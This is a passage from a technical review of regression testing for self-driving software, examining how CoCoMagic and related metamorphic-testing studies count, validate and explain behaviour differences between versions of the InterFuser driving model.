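Each attribute adds at most 1 to the squared distance, so two scenes can be more than 2 apart only if at least five attributes differ. Busy scenes have more attributes, so they can be further apart than quiet ones. A strict distance threshold may discard a second difference on a nearly empty street while keeping one in heavy traffic.

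The result can also depend on which scene comes first. Suppose one scene has pedestrians 10 and 11 metres ahead, and the other has a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and the car from the previous example. Both scenes have two moving objects, so the formula can start with either. If it starts with the scene containing two pedestrians, it matches both to the other scene's pedestrian, leaves the car unmatched and gives a distance of 0.02. If it starts with the scene containing the car, it has to match the car to a pedestrian, and the distance is 1.26. A tester can avoid this by calculating the distance both ways and using the larger value.

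CoCoMEGA's distance omits the ego vehicle and its route, so two scenes with the same weather and the same arrangement of surrounding traffic have a distance of zero, even if one is on a straight road and the other is at a junction.

The distance measure also compares only the follow-up scenarios of two test pairs. Suppose one pair adds rain and a pedestrian to an empty, dry street, while another adds rain to a dry street where the pedestrian is already present. The two follow-up scenarios are identical, so the distance is zero. But only the first pair tests whether the car slows down because of the pedestrian. Adding the distance between the source scenarios would distinguish the two pairs.

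### Six test pairs, counted several ways

The next table lists six invented test pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each pair has a position on a line, and the distance between two pairs is the difference between their positions.

| Pair | Violation extents (reference, updated) | Violation difference | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.2, 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0, 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0, 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
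| D | 1.4, 0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| E | 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| F | 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 |

If the tester considers the pairs from the highest violation difference to the lowest, the thresholds give these counts:

| Severity threshold | Distance threshold 0 | Distance threshold 1.0 | Distance threshold 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The same six results can therefore give any count from 1 to 6.

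The count also depends on the order in which the tester considers the pairs. With a severity threshold of 1.0 and a distance threshold of 1.6, the tester admits A first. It then rejects B and C, which are each 1.2 from A, and D, which is 0.3 from A. It admits E, which is 3.0 from A, for a count of 2. If the tester instead considers the pairs in the order the search found them (B, A, C, D, E), it admits B and rejects A. It then admits C, which is 2.4 from B, rejects D, which is too close to C, and admits E, which is 1.8 from C, for a count of 3.

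The sets {A, E} and {B, C, E} both meet the two conditions, and the published definition doesn't specify which one to use. It seems best to start with the highest violation difference, so that the tester keeps the most severe example from each cluster. CoCoMEGA does something similar during its search in a step called fitness clearing, which sorts the candidates by score and works down the list, removing lower-scoring candidates that are too close to a better one. Starting with the highest difference won't always give the largest possible count, but barring ties, another tester with the same results can reproduce the count.

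### Where the thresholds come from

In the revised paper, Yousefizadeh and colleagues use severity thresholds from 1.0 to 2.3 and distance thresholds from 0 to 4.0. They based the upper limits on their own results, in which about 80% of the violation differences were below 2.3 and about 95% of the distances between test pairs were below 4.0. The September 2025 version used the same distance thresholds but severity thresholds from 0.5 to 2.0, with 2.0 at about the 70th percentile.

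Both versions report counts across the whole range of thresholds, which is much better than choosing one convenient setting, because the choice can affect which search looks best. In the revised paper, for example, a standard genetic algorithm, a simpler evolutionary search that the researchers used for comparison, becomes competitive with CoCoMagic late in the search when the severity threshold is 1.0 and the distance threshold is 2.2.

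A high severity threshold can exclude the intersection case, in which the car drives past a pedestrian on a crosswalk without slowing down. Its violation difference is 1.14, so it counts at the lowest of the revised paper's six severity thresholds, 1.0, but not at 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 or 2.3.

Percentiles also make the scale depend on the results of one experiment. Suppose a second update affects the same test pairs, but every violation difference is a tenth as large. A threshold at the 80th percentile would fall from 2.3 to 0.23, so the count would be the same for both updates, even though the second had changed the driving far less.

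This isn't a problem when comparing search methods on the same two versions, as in the CoCoMagic study, because the same thresholds apply to every method. A tester who wants to compare this month's update with last month's should fix both thresholds in advance. The severity threshold could be a speed error that matters on the roads in question, as long as it is larger than the noise found by comparing the reference version with itself.

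Choosing a distance threshold is harder. In the revised study, thresholds of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 removed about 10%, 30% and 50% of the test pairs, but those shares would change with another set of scenes. The tester could look at a few dozen pairs of scenes at various distances and judge at what distance the two scenes in a pair stop looking like the same test.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

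A search looks for situations in which the versions differ, and it may repeatedly return to one that rarely occurs on the road. Finding 20 distinct differences in 500 simulations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the versions differ on 4% of drives. Converting the 20 into failures per kilometre requires knowing how often each situation occurs on the road.

To estimate the regression rate, the tester needs scenes drawn at random from the driving the car will actually do. If 300 such scenes show no regression, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1% of scenes. CoCoMagic's execution scenarios, the recorded situations it uses as its standard of realism, wouldn't be suitable. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded them in the simulator and, in the revised study, took equal numbers from each map, so the mix doesn't match any real city's traffic.

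A low count may just mean that the search was short. In the study, counts rose as searches used more simulations. The September 2025 version of the paper reports an average of only 2.2 distinct differences per search with a budget of 200 simulations, a severity threshold of 1.0 and a distance threshold of 2.0. Even if the count stops rising, the search may be stuck in one part of the space while differences remain elsewhere.

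An average of 2.2 findings per search over ten searches could mean 22 different findings or the same two or three found repeatedly. To get one figure for an update, a tester should pool the test pairs from all the searches before applying the distance threshold.

The number of distinct differences can be higher or lower than the number of faults. A single fault that made the retrained InterFuser miss pedestrians in rain, at night and beside a parked bus could produce three distinct differences. Two separate faults in nearly identical scenes would count as one. Yousefizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture every aspect of quality or diversity, and they call it "a practical proxy for how thoroughly an AS [autonomous system] has been challenged". That description is reasonable, at least when the thresholds and the budget stay the same.

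They also suggest that finding fewer unexpected differences is stronger evidence of a robust system. This doesn't follow, because the count misses faults that are equally bad in both versions, and an update that repairs many old faults produces a high count.

### An improvement can hide a regression

The violation difference has no sign, so a count of ten could mean ten regressions, ten improvements or a mixture. The distance threshold makes this worse, because it can exclude a regression for being too close to an improvement.

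This happens among the six test pairs above. With thresholds of 1.0 and 1.6, and starting from the highest violation difference, the counted pairs are A and E. In A, the updated version fixed an old violation. B and C are new violations, excluded only because they are too close to A. Someone who read only the list of distinct differences would not learn that the update broke anything that used to work.

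The tester should therefore sort the pairs by what happened to each version first, and apply the distance threshold within each category afterwards.

### A format for reporting the result

Sorting requires a limit above which a version counts as breaking the relation. CoCoMagic uses a violation extent of 0.2 as its limit for repeating a run, and the same limit would work here. The table applies it to the six invented pairs, with a severity threshold of 1.0 and a distance threshold of 1.6.

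| Category | Pairs above the severity threshold | Distinct differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly broken: only the updated version breaks the relation | 2 (B and C) | 2 |
| Newly fixed: only the reference version breaks it | 2 (A and D) | 1 |
| Broken in both, and worse after the update | 1 (E) | 1 |
| Broken in both, and better after the update | 0 | 0 |

The total is now 4 instead of 2, and the two new violations are visible. The middle column is also worth printing because it shows how many near-duplicates the distance threshold removed.

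The report also needs the settings that produced these numbers:

- the relations tested, with separate tables for speed and steering, since a threshold of 1.0 means something different in metres per second and in degrees
- both thresholds, the distance formula and the order in which the tester admitted pairs
- the number of searches, the simulations allowed in each, and whether the tester pooled the results
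- the number of repeat runs, the rule for starting them and the way the tester combined their scores

Faults that are about equally bad in both versions need a separate list, which the tester can make using the smaller of the two violation extents. An empty list would be weak evidence that no such faults exist, because CoCoMagic doesn't search for them.

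## Checking alarms against human judgement and known faults

Repeated runs remove many alarms caused by simulator noise, and a distance threshold removes near-duplicates. An alarm that survives both can still be harmless, and the update may have caused faults that raised no alarm. Testers measure these errors with precision, the share of alarms that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that raise an alarm. For example, if 80 of 100 alarms are real and the update caused 200 regressions, precision is 80% and recall is 40%.

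To calculate either percentage, a tester needs another way to know which problems are real. Researchers have asked drivers for their opinions, and they have planted faults in software.

### What drivers thought of RMT's alarms

Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded the three with less than a year's driving experience. They sampled 345 pairs of images, each with the speeds or steering angles that VGG16 had predicted. Up to eight people rated each pair from 1 to 7 on how real the altered image looked and, separately, on how reasonable the new prediction was. The raters didn't know which predictions had broken a rule.

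The table shows the ratings for reasonableness, where 7 is the most reasonable. The paper gives medians for some groups and averages for others.

| Rule | Predictions that kept the rule | Predictions that broke it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down for a roadside pedestrian or speed-limit sign | Median 6 | Median 6 |
| Same steering when lane lines disappear | Median 5 | Median 6 |
| Same steering when trees replace buildings | Median 5 | Average 4 |
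| Slow down at night | Median 6 | Average 5 |

If the alarms pointed to real faults, the right-hand column should be much lower than the middle one. It is somewhat lower for the last two rules. For the others, drivers found the flagged predictions about as reasonable as the unflagged ones.

The sample contained few violations, so this result is weak evidence either way. For the pedestrian rules, violations made up 5.36% of the sample, which would match 3 cases in 56. This low share is odd for the rule that requires a 30% fall in speed, because VGG16 broke it in 95.68% of all cases. The raters also agreed only moderately, with an average Krippendorff's alpha for reasonableness of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

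Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the raters regarded the violations as likely faults. One reason they give is that predictions that kept the rules had a lower average rating than those that broke them. On a scale where high means reasonable, this would mean the raters found the violations more reasonable, so either the paper misstates the comparison or the conclusion doesn't follow. They acknowledge the shortage of violations and plan to use a balanced sample in future work.

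### Where AutoMT and drivers disagreed

Liang and colleagues used a better-balanced set of cases. They showed 118 pairs of short driving videos to 15 licensed drivers aged 18 to 60. For each pair, the drivers judged whether the system's predicted speed or steering was reasonable, given the change to the scene. The table gives each outcome as a share of all cases.

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
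| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Liang and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates of 14.8% and 19.0%, but these are shares of all cases, which makes the errors look rarer than they are. Relations were broken in 44.1% of cases, drivers saw a problem in 48.3%, and both happened in 29.3%. Precision was therefore about 66% and recall about 61%, meaning that about a third of the alarms looked fine to drivers and the relations missed about two in five of the cases that drivers objected to.

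Overall, the drivers and the relations agreed in 66.2% of cases. If both had objected just as often but at random, they would have agreed in about 50%. The drivers also disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25), so some of the mismatch may be due to the drivers rather than the relations.

In one false alarm, AutoMT added snow and the driving system kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but drivers thought the conditions were safe enough to keep that speed. Liang and colleagues reply that a car should in principle slow down in snow. This is a reasonable reply, because a person watching a video can't feel how slippery the road is. The drivers were more convincing about a fault that AutoMT missed. AutoMT added a red light and the system only slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

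These percentages don't apply to CoCoMagic, because AutoMT tested each network separately on edited videos, while CoCoMagic compares two versions in a simulator. Comparing versions might improve precision. If slowing down is unnecessary in light snow, both versions may well keep their speed, and the violation difference would then be near zero and raise no alarm. But CoCoMagic searches for the largest differences, and may find them in odd scenes where the relation makes little sense.

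### Follow-up scenes that look wrong

A violation is also hard to interpret if the follow-up scene could not occur, or if the alteration changed more than the tester intended. The same 15 drivers rated the realism of AutoMT's follow-up videos at 3.61 out of 5 on average. They rated 64.5% of the cases above "neutral", again with only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.27).

Three of the low-rated videos had different problems:

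- When AutoMT added a group of pedestrians, the image editor also removed some trees.
- A pedestrian appeared on a road where drivers thought people rarely walk.
- After AutoMT added a yellow roadside light, the video looked blurred and unnaturally smooth.

The pedestrian is the least worrying, since rare situations are worth testing. Liang and colleagues also dismiss the missing trees because they weren't critical to the test. That is harder to accept for a neural network, which may react to scenery that a human driver would ignore. VGG16, for example, often changed its steering when RMT replaced buildings with trees. Blur alone can also change a prediction.

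CARLA can add a pedestrian without altering the trees, but a search can still produce implausible scenes. To discourage this, CoCoMagic can penalise test pairs that differ too much from the execution scenarios, and it can start the search from those scenarios instead of random ones. The figures below are from the revised paper by Yousefizadeh and colleagues.

| Search settings | Average distance from execution scenarios | Average violation difference |
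| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither measure | 2.94 | 1.41 |
| Penalty only | 2.73 | 1.35 |
| Starting from execution scenarios only | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Both measures | 1.55 | 0.91 |

The scenes became more familiar and the differences smaller, although only the fall to 0.91 was statistically significant. Some of the larger differences may have come from implausible scenes, or the most severe regressions may occur in situations that the recordings don't include. Ratings of the scenes by drivers could help to settle this, but the study didn't collect any.

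Another weakness of the penalty is that it uses only the distance of whichever scene is closer to a recording, the source or the follow-up. A test pair whose source scene closely matches a recording can therefore avoid a penalty even if its follow-up is far from every recording.

### Planting faults to measure recall

Drivers can judge only the cases they see. To find out what a set of relations misses, researchers need known faults. They can make many copies of a program, plant a small fault in each, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and count how many of the faulty copies, called mutants, the tests detect.

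Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, compared metamorphic testing with an oracle on five Java programs. They trained computing students with no commercial experience and had them devise the relations within a single day. For comparison, they ran random tests with the original program as the oracle. A small number of diverse relations detected faults about as well as the oracle did, even when the students chose the relations without any particular method.

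Single relations can do much worse. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) measured how many mutants each relation detected in several programs, including BBMap, which matches fragments of DNA to a reference genome, and IBk, a simple machine-learning classifier. For BBMap, the best of eight relations detected 60% of the mutants, the next best 36% and the worst 3%. For IBk, individual relations detected between 8% and 34%. The two best BBMap relations together must detect between 60% and 96%, depending on how many mutants they both detect.

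Relations need to be diverse to catch different kinds of faults. CoCoMagic has eleven relations, but five check only whether speed falls and the other six check only whether steering stays the same. All eleven could miss a fault that makes the car run red lights.

The results for Java programs are encouraging but hard to apply to driving. Those programs had clear specifications, so relations could follow from what the programs were supposed to compute, but most driving relations have no such basis. There seems to be no comparable published study that plants known faults in a self-driving system and counts how many a set of metamorphic relations detects, though one may exist. Baidu confirmed the LiDAR problem that Zhou and Sun reported in Apollo, and vendors confirmed faults that Iqbal found. These confirmations show that some violations came from real faults, but not how many faults the relations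 missed.

### CoCoMagic's unknown regressions

To make the updated version of InterFuser, Yousefizadeh and colleagues generated more training data with InterFuser's own tools and retrained the original model on it. Retraining this way resembles a normal update, so the experiment is realistic. But it also means that nobody knows which regressions the retraining introduced, so nobody can calculate what share CoCoMagic missed. No other study of two versions of a driving system seems to report that figure either.

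Comparing search methods doesn't solve the problem. In the revised paper, CoCoMagic's average violation difference was 53% higher than a standard genetic algorithm's and 40% higher than random search's. All three methods used the same relations, so they would all miss a regression that the relations don't cover. They would also miss faults that the scoring formulas hide, such as a brief swerve that disappears in an average.

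Precision is unknown too, because the 12.9% false-positive rate covers only simulator noise and invalid runs. Yousefizadeh and colleagues asked four industry experts to rate explanations of the differences, but not to judge whether individual alarms were real.

### What does a violation prove?

In their revised paper, Yousefizadeh and colleagues write that a violation "does confirm the presence of a safety-relevant problem", because the car has not responded to the altered scene as the relation requires. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that overly strict relations could produce false positives.

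The first statement is defensible. If a relation is a necessary safety property, as the paper holds, then breaking it is a safety problem by definition, just as a program that breaks sin(π − x) = sin x must be wrong. The reference version strengthens the argument. In the intersection case, the original InterFuser stopped for the pedestrian, which shows that stopping was possible, but the retrained version did not. A developer would want to know about that loss even if the car happened to miss the pedestrian.

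But running the test doesn't show that the relation is necessary in the scene being tested. A car already moving very slowly at night doesn't need to slow down further, and an update that stops it doing so may only have removed unnecessary braking. AutoMT's results suggest that this isn't rare, since drivers saw no problem in about a third of the violations. Elsewhere in the revision, Yousefizadeh and colleagues write more cautiously that violations "may indicate degradations or unexpected side effects".

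The cautious wording is right because a repeatable violation confirms that the system broke the relation, but confirms a safety problem only if the relation was appropriate for that scene. It almost certainly was for the pedestrian on the crosswalk.

*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) proposes a method for finding out when a relation applies. It generates many test inputs, records which ones violate each relation, and looks for patterns that could narrow the relation's scope. For instance, if nearly all violations of the night relation came from cars travelling below 20 km/h, a tester might add a minimum speed to the relation. But a real fault that occurs only at low speed would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to look at the driving before excluding those cases.

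### A validation that a team could run

A team could measure both kinds of error by combining planted faults with human ratings. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes a suitable way to plant the faults but doesn't test it. The tester alters the messages that one part of the driving system sends to another, rather than changing the code. They could, for example, delete a detected pedestrian for one second, move an obstacle or add one that doesn't exist. Shin would choose these faults through a formal hazard analysis, which works backwards from dangerous outcomes to the messages that could cause them.

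The proposal is mainly for modular systems, but InterFuser passes its map of nearby objects and the state of traffic lights to a separate safety controller. A team could alter that information on the way. The first half of the validation would run like this:

1. Make 20 copies of the reference version and plant one fault in each.
2. Drive each copy through scenes designed to trigger its fault. Drop the fault if it never makes the car break a safety limit that the unaltered version respects.
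3. Have testers who don't know the faults fix the thresholds, then search for differences between each remaining copy and the reference version.
4. Compare the reference version with itself in the same way, to see how many alarms noise produces.

A copy differs from the reference version only in its planted fault, so any difference in behaviour that persists over enough repeated runs must come from that fault. Suppose the team drops four faults and gets these results for the other 16 (the numbers are invented).

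| Planted fault | Copies | Copies that raised a regression alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians missing from the object map | 6 | 6 |
| Obstacles appear 2 metres too far away | 5 | 4 |
| Red lights reported as green | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The breakdown is more useful than the 63% total, which would have been higher if the team had planted more pedestrian faults. The zero for traffic lights means the team needs a separate test for them. At the revised paper's average of 7.44 hours per CoCoMagic search, the 16 searches would take about five days.

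Planted faults may be simpler than the ones retraining causes. Shin points out that researchers have mostly used ordinary software to study whether tests that detect simple faults also detect complex ones. Shin also calls for an open catalogue of real driving faults. Until one exists, a team can add faults from its own past bug reports.

The second half uses the real update. The team generates 2,000 random test pairs, runs both versions on them and samples pairs with and without a regression alarm. Five drivers watch each sampled pair, with the two versions side by side in random order. They don't see the scores or know which version is new. They say whether one version drives less safely, and the majority decides. The team can include a few clips from the planted-fault copies, where it already knows the answer, to check whether the drivers are paying attention.

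| | Test pairs | Pairs rated | Judged to be regressions | Estimated regressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 200 | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| No alarm | 1,800 | 300 | 9 | 54 |

Precision is 70/100, or 70%. The team rated half of the alarms but only a sixth of the other pairs, so each regression found among the rated alarms counts as two, and each found among the other rated pairs counts as six. Recall is therefore 140/(140 + 54), or about 72%. Calculating it directly from the rated pairs, as 70/(70 + 9), would overstate it at 89%.

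The recall figure is also uncertain because it relies on a sample of 300 pairs without an alarm, 9 of which were regressions. The true share of regressions among such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%. Even if the estimate of 140 is exactly right, recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 83%.

Mistakes by the drivers matter most among the pairs without an alarm, because real regressions are rare there. If the majority wrongly objects to 2% of harmless pairs, those mistakes would account for about 6 of the 9 objections. With only 3 real regressions, the estimated recall would rise to 89%. A second group should therefore check all 9 pairs and some of those that the first group passed.

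The team can test a different margin or tolerance on the same recordings and ratings, without new simulator runs. It recalculates the scores, sees which rated pairs would now raise an alarm, and counts each pair with its original weight, 2 for the first group and 6 for the second. The team should then measure the chosen setting on a fresh sample, because a setting tuned to these 400 pairs will probably do better on them than on others.

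## Explaining the differences and deciding about the update

A tester who spent ten minutes on each of the 359 alarms that remained after repeated runs in the revised CoCoMagic study would need about 60 hours to inspect them all. Many probably have the same few causes. Yousefizadeh and colleagues look for these causes with RuleFit, a method that summarises the test pairs as short rules about the scenes in which the two versions differ.

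### How RuleFit produces a rule

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, learns to predict a number from a description of each case. In CoCoMagic, each case is a test pair, and its description covers both scenarios, including the car's starting speed, the positions of objects and the weather. RuleFit learns to predict the pair's signed score, which is positive for a regression and negative for an improvement.

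1. RuleFit trains many decision trees. A decision tree sorts the test pairs with yes/no questions, such as "Is a pedestrian within 5 metres?", so that pairs with similar scores end up together. In CoCoMagic, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
2. Each path through a tree becomes a rule. For example, a path might answer "yes" to the pedestrian question and "no" to "Is the car faster than 10 km/h?". The resulting rule equals 1 if a pedestrian is that close and the car is that slow, and 0 otherwise.
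3. A linear model gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply.
4. A technique called Lasso penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Those rules drop out, and CoCoMagic keeps at most 30.

Leaving out some similar terms for the original features, the prediction for a test pair x is:

ŷ = b + Σ wₖ · rₖ(x)

Here b is a baseline, rₖ(x) is 1 if rule k applies and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the rule's weight. Lasso finds the baseline and weights that minimise:

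Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ · Σ |wₖ|

The first sum covers all the training pairs, and y is a pair's actual signed score. A larger λ penalizes the weights more, so fewer rules remain.

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and the model has kept three rules (all invented).

| Rule | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian within 5 metres and car slower than 10 km/h | +0.9 |
| Darkness and car slower than 10 km/h | −0.6 |
| Heavy rain | +0.2 |

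For a slow car near a pedestrian on a dry night, the model predicts 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.4, a mild regression. If the actual score is 1.3, the error is 0.9.

### Three rules about the retrained InterFuser

The revised paper lists several rules from one run of RuleFit, in plain English. These are three of them:

- The car is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close (regression).
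- A pedestrian on the left is moving towards the right (improvement).
- The car is moving slowly in very dark conditions (improvement).

If a pedestrian very close on the left steps to the right in front of a slow car, both pedestrian rules apply, and their weights shift the prediction in opposite directions. The list doesn't give the weights, so a reader can't tell what the prediction would be.

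The rule about darkness may reflect the night relation's weakness at low speeds rather than better driving. If the original version held 9 km/h and the retrained one slowed to 7 km/h (invented numbers), the score would improve even though 9 km/h was already safe.

The plain wording also leaves out the thresholds. "Extremely close" could mean one metre or four, and a tester who wants to recreate the situation needs to know which.

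The September 2025 version of the paper printed its most important rule with the numbers included. The rule had three conditions:

- In the source scenario, the car was less than 23.78 metres to the left of its starting point during the third quarter of its path.
- The source scenario had at most 16 static objects.
- In the follow-up scenario, the car was less than 68.73 metres to the left of its starting point at the midpoint of its path.

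The rule applied to 71.03% of the test pairs and predicted that the updated version would do worse by 0.492. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that the car may have been turning left or changing lanes, but a car driving straight ahead also meets both position conditions. The rule is therefore too broad to give a developer much idea where to look.

### How accurate are the rules?

For the revised paper, the researchers used 2,573 test pairs, of which 1,967 showed a difference between the versions and 606 did not. They trained RuleFit on 80% of the pairs, had it predict the scores of the rest, and did this 500 times with different random seeds. They also tested two other models built from decision trees, which are harder to read because they use many more paths. (In the September 2025 version, these models averaged about 1,010 and 1,589 paths, against fewer than 29 rules for RuleFit.)

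| Model | Mean absolute error, revised paper |
| --- | --- |
| RuleFit | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 0.68 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.67 |

RuleFit used an average of 28.72 rules with 2.09 conditions each. Choosing a readable model reduces accuracy very little, but none of the models is accurate. In the revised paper, CoCoMagic's average violation difference is 1.35 or 1.55, depending on the experiment, so an error of 0.71 is about half a typical difference.

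A model that always guesses zero would be a useful baseline. If the difference averaged 1.35 across the 1,967 pairs that had one, the baseline's error would be 1,967 × 1.35 / 2,573, or about 1.03. By that rough estimate, RuleFit removes only about a third of the error.

The share of pairs for which the model predicts the correct sign would be more useful for deciding about an update than the mean absolute error. If a pair scores −0.3 and the model predicts +0.3, the error is 0.6, which is below the average, but the model has mistaken an improvement for a regression.

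The error on new scenes may also be higher than 0.71. CoCoMagic's search makes many near-copies of its best test pairs, and a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Training on some searches and testing on others would be a fairer check.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues also report full coverage, meaning that every test pair with a difference met the conditions of at least one rule. This is a weak test, because 29 rules that each applied to a random fifth of the pairs would together cover about 99.8% of them. Decision trees also produce opposite conditions, such as "rain above 50%" and "rain at or below 50%", and those two rules alone would cover every possible scene. Comparing the share of regressions among the pairs that match a rule with the share among all pairs would be more informative.

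### What the four experts rated

Four industry experts rated the top ten rules from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how useful they would be in choosing which conditions to test first. The rules averaged 4.0 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness. Of the 40 clarity ratings, 31 were "easy" or "very easy". Of the 40 usefulness ratings, 30 were in the top two categories and none were in the bottom two.

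These ratings show that the rules are readable and seem useful to people in the field, but not that the rules are correct, because the experts did not use them to find a fault. Both sets of 40 ratings come from the same four people, so each set is much weaker evidence than 40 separate opinions. A stronger study would give one group of developers the rules and another only the alarms, then compare how quickly each group found the problem.

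### A rule is not a cause

Yousefizadeh and colleagues call this step "root cause analysis" but describe the rules as starting points for investigation, not definitive diagnoses. The cautious description is the accurate one, partly because of how the search collects its data. If an early high-scoring test pair happens to have a pedestrian on the left, the search keeps varying that pair and soon produces dozens of high-scoring pairs with a pedestrian on the left. RuleFit may then produce a rule about the left side even if the retrained version handles pedestrians on the right just as badly.

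A tester can check whether the pedestrian's side matters by taking a few test pairs that match the rule, moving the pedestrian to the same distance on the right, and rerunning both versions with everything else unchanged. If the regression remains, the side probably doesn't matter. It also helps to run RuleFit many times and focus on the rules that recur, since Lasso may choose almost arbitrarily between two features that usually occur together.

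Even a confirmed rule describes only the scene, not what went wrong inside the neural network. InterFuser lets the tester look further because it outputs a map of the objects it has detected. If the pedestrian is missing from the retrained version's map, the developers should start with perception. If the pedestrian is there and in the right place, they should look at the planned path and the safety controller.

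### From alarm to decision

The rules can reduce the 60 hours of inspection. A tester could watch three alarms for each of 29 rules, which takes about 14 hours. The tester could then watch some of the alarms whose scores the model predicted least accurately, since those may have causes that no rule describes. Alarms with a collision or a person close to the car should come first, even when other alarms score higher, as in the intersection case.

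For each alarm, the tester can then work through these steps:

1. Watch all four runs and compare the speeds, including those in the source scenario.
2. Check that the metamorphic relation makes sense in this scene. Should a good driver really have slowed down here?
3. Look for collisions and near misses.
4. Decide whether to fix the problem, accept the change or investigate further.

A near miss is hard to judge from one recording, because the car may have been lucky. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that can help. Foresee searches simulator runs without a failure for moments when the car nearly hit something. It then reruns a short segment around each moment with small changes, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. In CARLA, this exposed 128.70% more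 failures than choosing the moments at random, and 38.09% more than an existing failure predictor.

For the intersection case, the tester could clip the few seconds around the crosswalk and start the pedestrian slightly earlier or later. The tester should run both versions on every clip. Foresee can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle that CARLA accepts, so some clips could make a crash unavoidable. If the reference version also crashes, the clip is not evidence against the update.

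The table shows how a few alarms might turn out. The top row is the intersection case, and the others are invented.

| What the tester finds | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The updated car passes close to a pedestrian on a crosswalk without slowing, where the old version stopped | Fix |
| On an empty road at night, the updated car stays at 9 km/h, where the old version slowed to 8 | Accept, and add a minimum speed to the relation |
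| The updated car already drives slowly on clear, empty streets, so it slows less when a pedestrian appears | Investigate why it drives slowly |
| The updated car fails to brake for a cyclist in two of ten runs, and the old version brakes every time | Investigate with more runs |

The tester should write down the reason for each "accept". Otherwise the same alarm will need the same discussion after the next update, and nobody will notice if the reason no longer holds.

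### Turning a regression into a lasting test

After fixing a regression, developers need a test that will show if it comes back. The original test pair isn't enough, because a version retrained on that one intersection might learn to stop there and still drive past pedestrians elsewhere.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, describe a method for making controlled variants of a known failure:

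1. A large language model reads the scenario and the data from the failed run, then drafts an explanation. The result is a pattern that records who was involved, how they interacted, what went wrong and which conditions every variant must keep.
2. The language model proposes variants with different traffic, routes or weather.
3. Ordinary code turns each proposal into a scenario that the simulator can run, and rejects impossible ones, such as a car placed off the road.
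4. Reviewers check the video and data from each run to see whether the system failed for the same reason as before.

The last step is necessary because a variant can fail for an unrelated reason. In one example, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the car's path. Without the pattern, a language model produced a variant in which the car ran a red light instead.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 30 failures that DriveFuzz had found in the open-source driving system Autoware, running in CARLA. For each failure, six language models each made one variant with the pattern and one without it. Two doctoral students helped process and assess the evidence.

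| Result, out of 180 variants | With the pattern | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly the same cause | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Clearly or partly the same cause | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

Only the difference in the bottom row is statistically significant (p = 0.011, compared with p = 0.104 for the row above). For nine of the failures, no language model produced a variant that clearly had the same cause. Up to four more rounds, with feedback from the earlier attempts, produced such a variant for three of the nine.

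Almost two-thirds of the variants were therefore not clear tests of the original fault, so a team can't add them to its test suite unchecked. A team comparing two versions can also filter them by keeping only the variants that the reference version passes and the faulty version fails repeatedly. This removes scenes that are too hard for both versions, but it doesn't prove that the remaining failures have the same cause as the original one.

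Each DriveFuzz failure comes from a single scenario, but a CoCoMagic alarm needs two, so to adapt the method the team would have to vary the source scenario and then apply the same perturbation to each variant. For the intersection case, it could change the junction, the traffic and the pedestrian's walking speed, but would always add a pedestrian to the crosswalk.

The team also has to decide how many clean runs are enough to accept a fix. For a fault that appeared in one run in five, the team needs 14 clean runs to bring the chance of overlooking it below 5%. A fix that involved retraining also needs a new comparison with the reference version.

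### What practitioners said about CoCoMagic

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing end-to-end driving systems to 21 practitioners at a car maker. One of the papers covered the 2025 version of CoCoMagic. They don't name the company, though two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars.

The only published feedback on it is one sentence reporting the practitioners' initial view that the approach "aligns with and could support regression testing of evolving system versions". That is mildly encouraging, but they had heard a presentation and had not tried the tool. Song and colleagues also caution that the practitioners' opinions may have shifted as they heard one paper after another.

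When discussing another tool, which searches for traffic violations, the practitioners explained that the company's systems could not yet run large numbers of freely altered simulations, because many of its scenarios came from recorded drives and were hard to modify. CoCoMagic would face the same obstacle, since it has to alter scenarios hundreds of times. The practitioners also said that differences in performance show up best near the limits of what a car can safely handle, so it makes sense to include such scenes when comparing versions.

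Before the review, practitioners at the company proposed 12 questions about testing. The question of how to build safety evidence that stays usable through rapid software updates came fifth, with an average rating of 3.80 out of 5, and the review covered only the top two.

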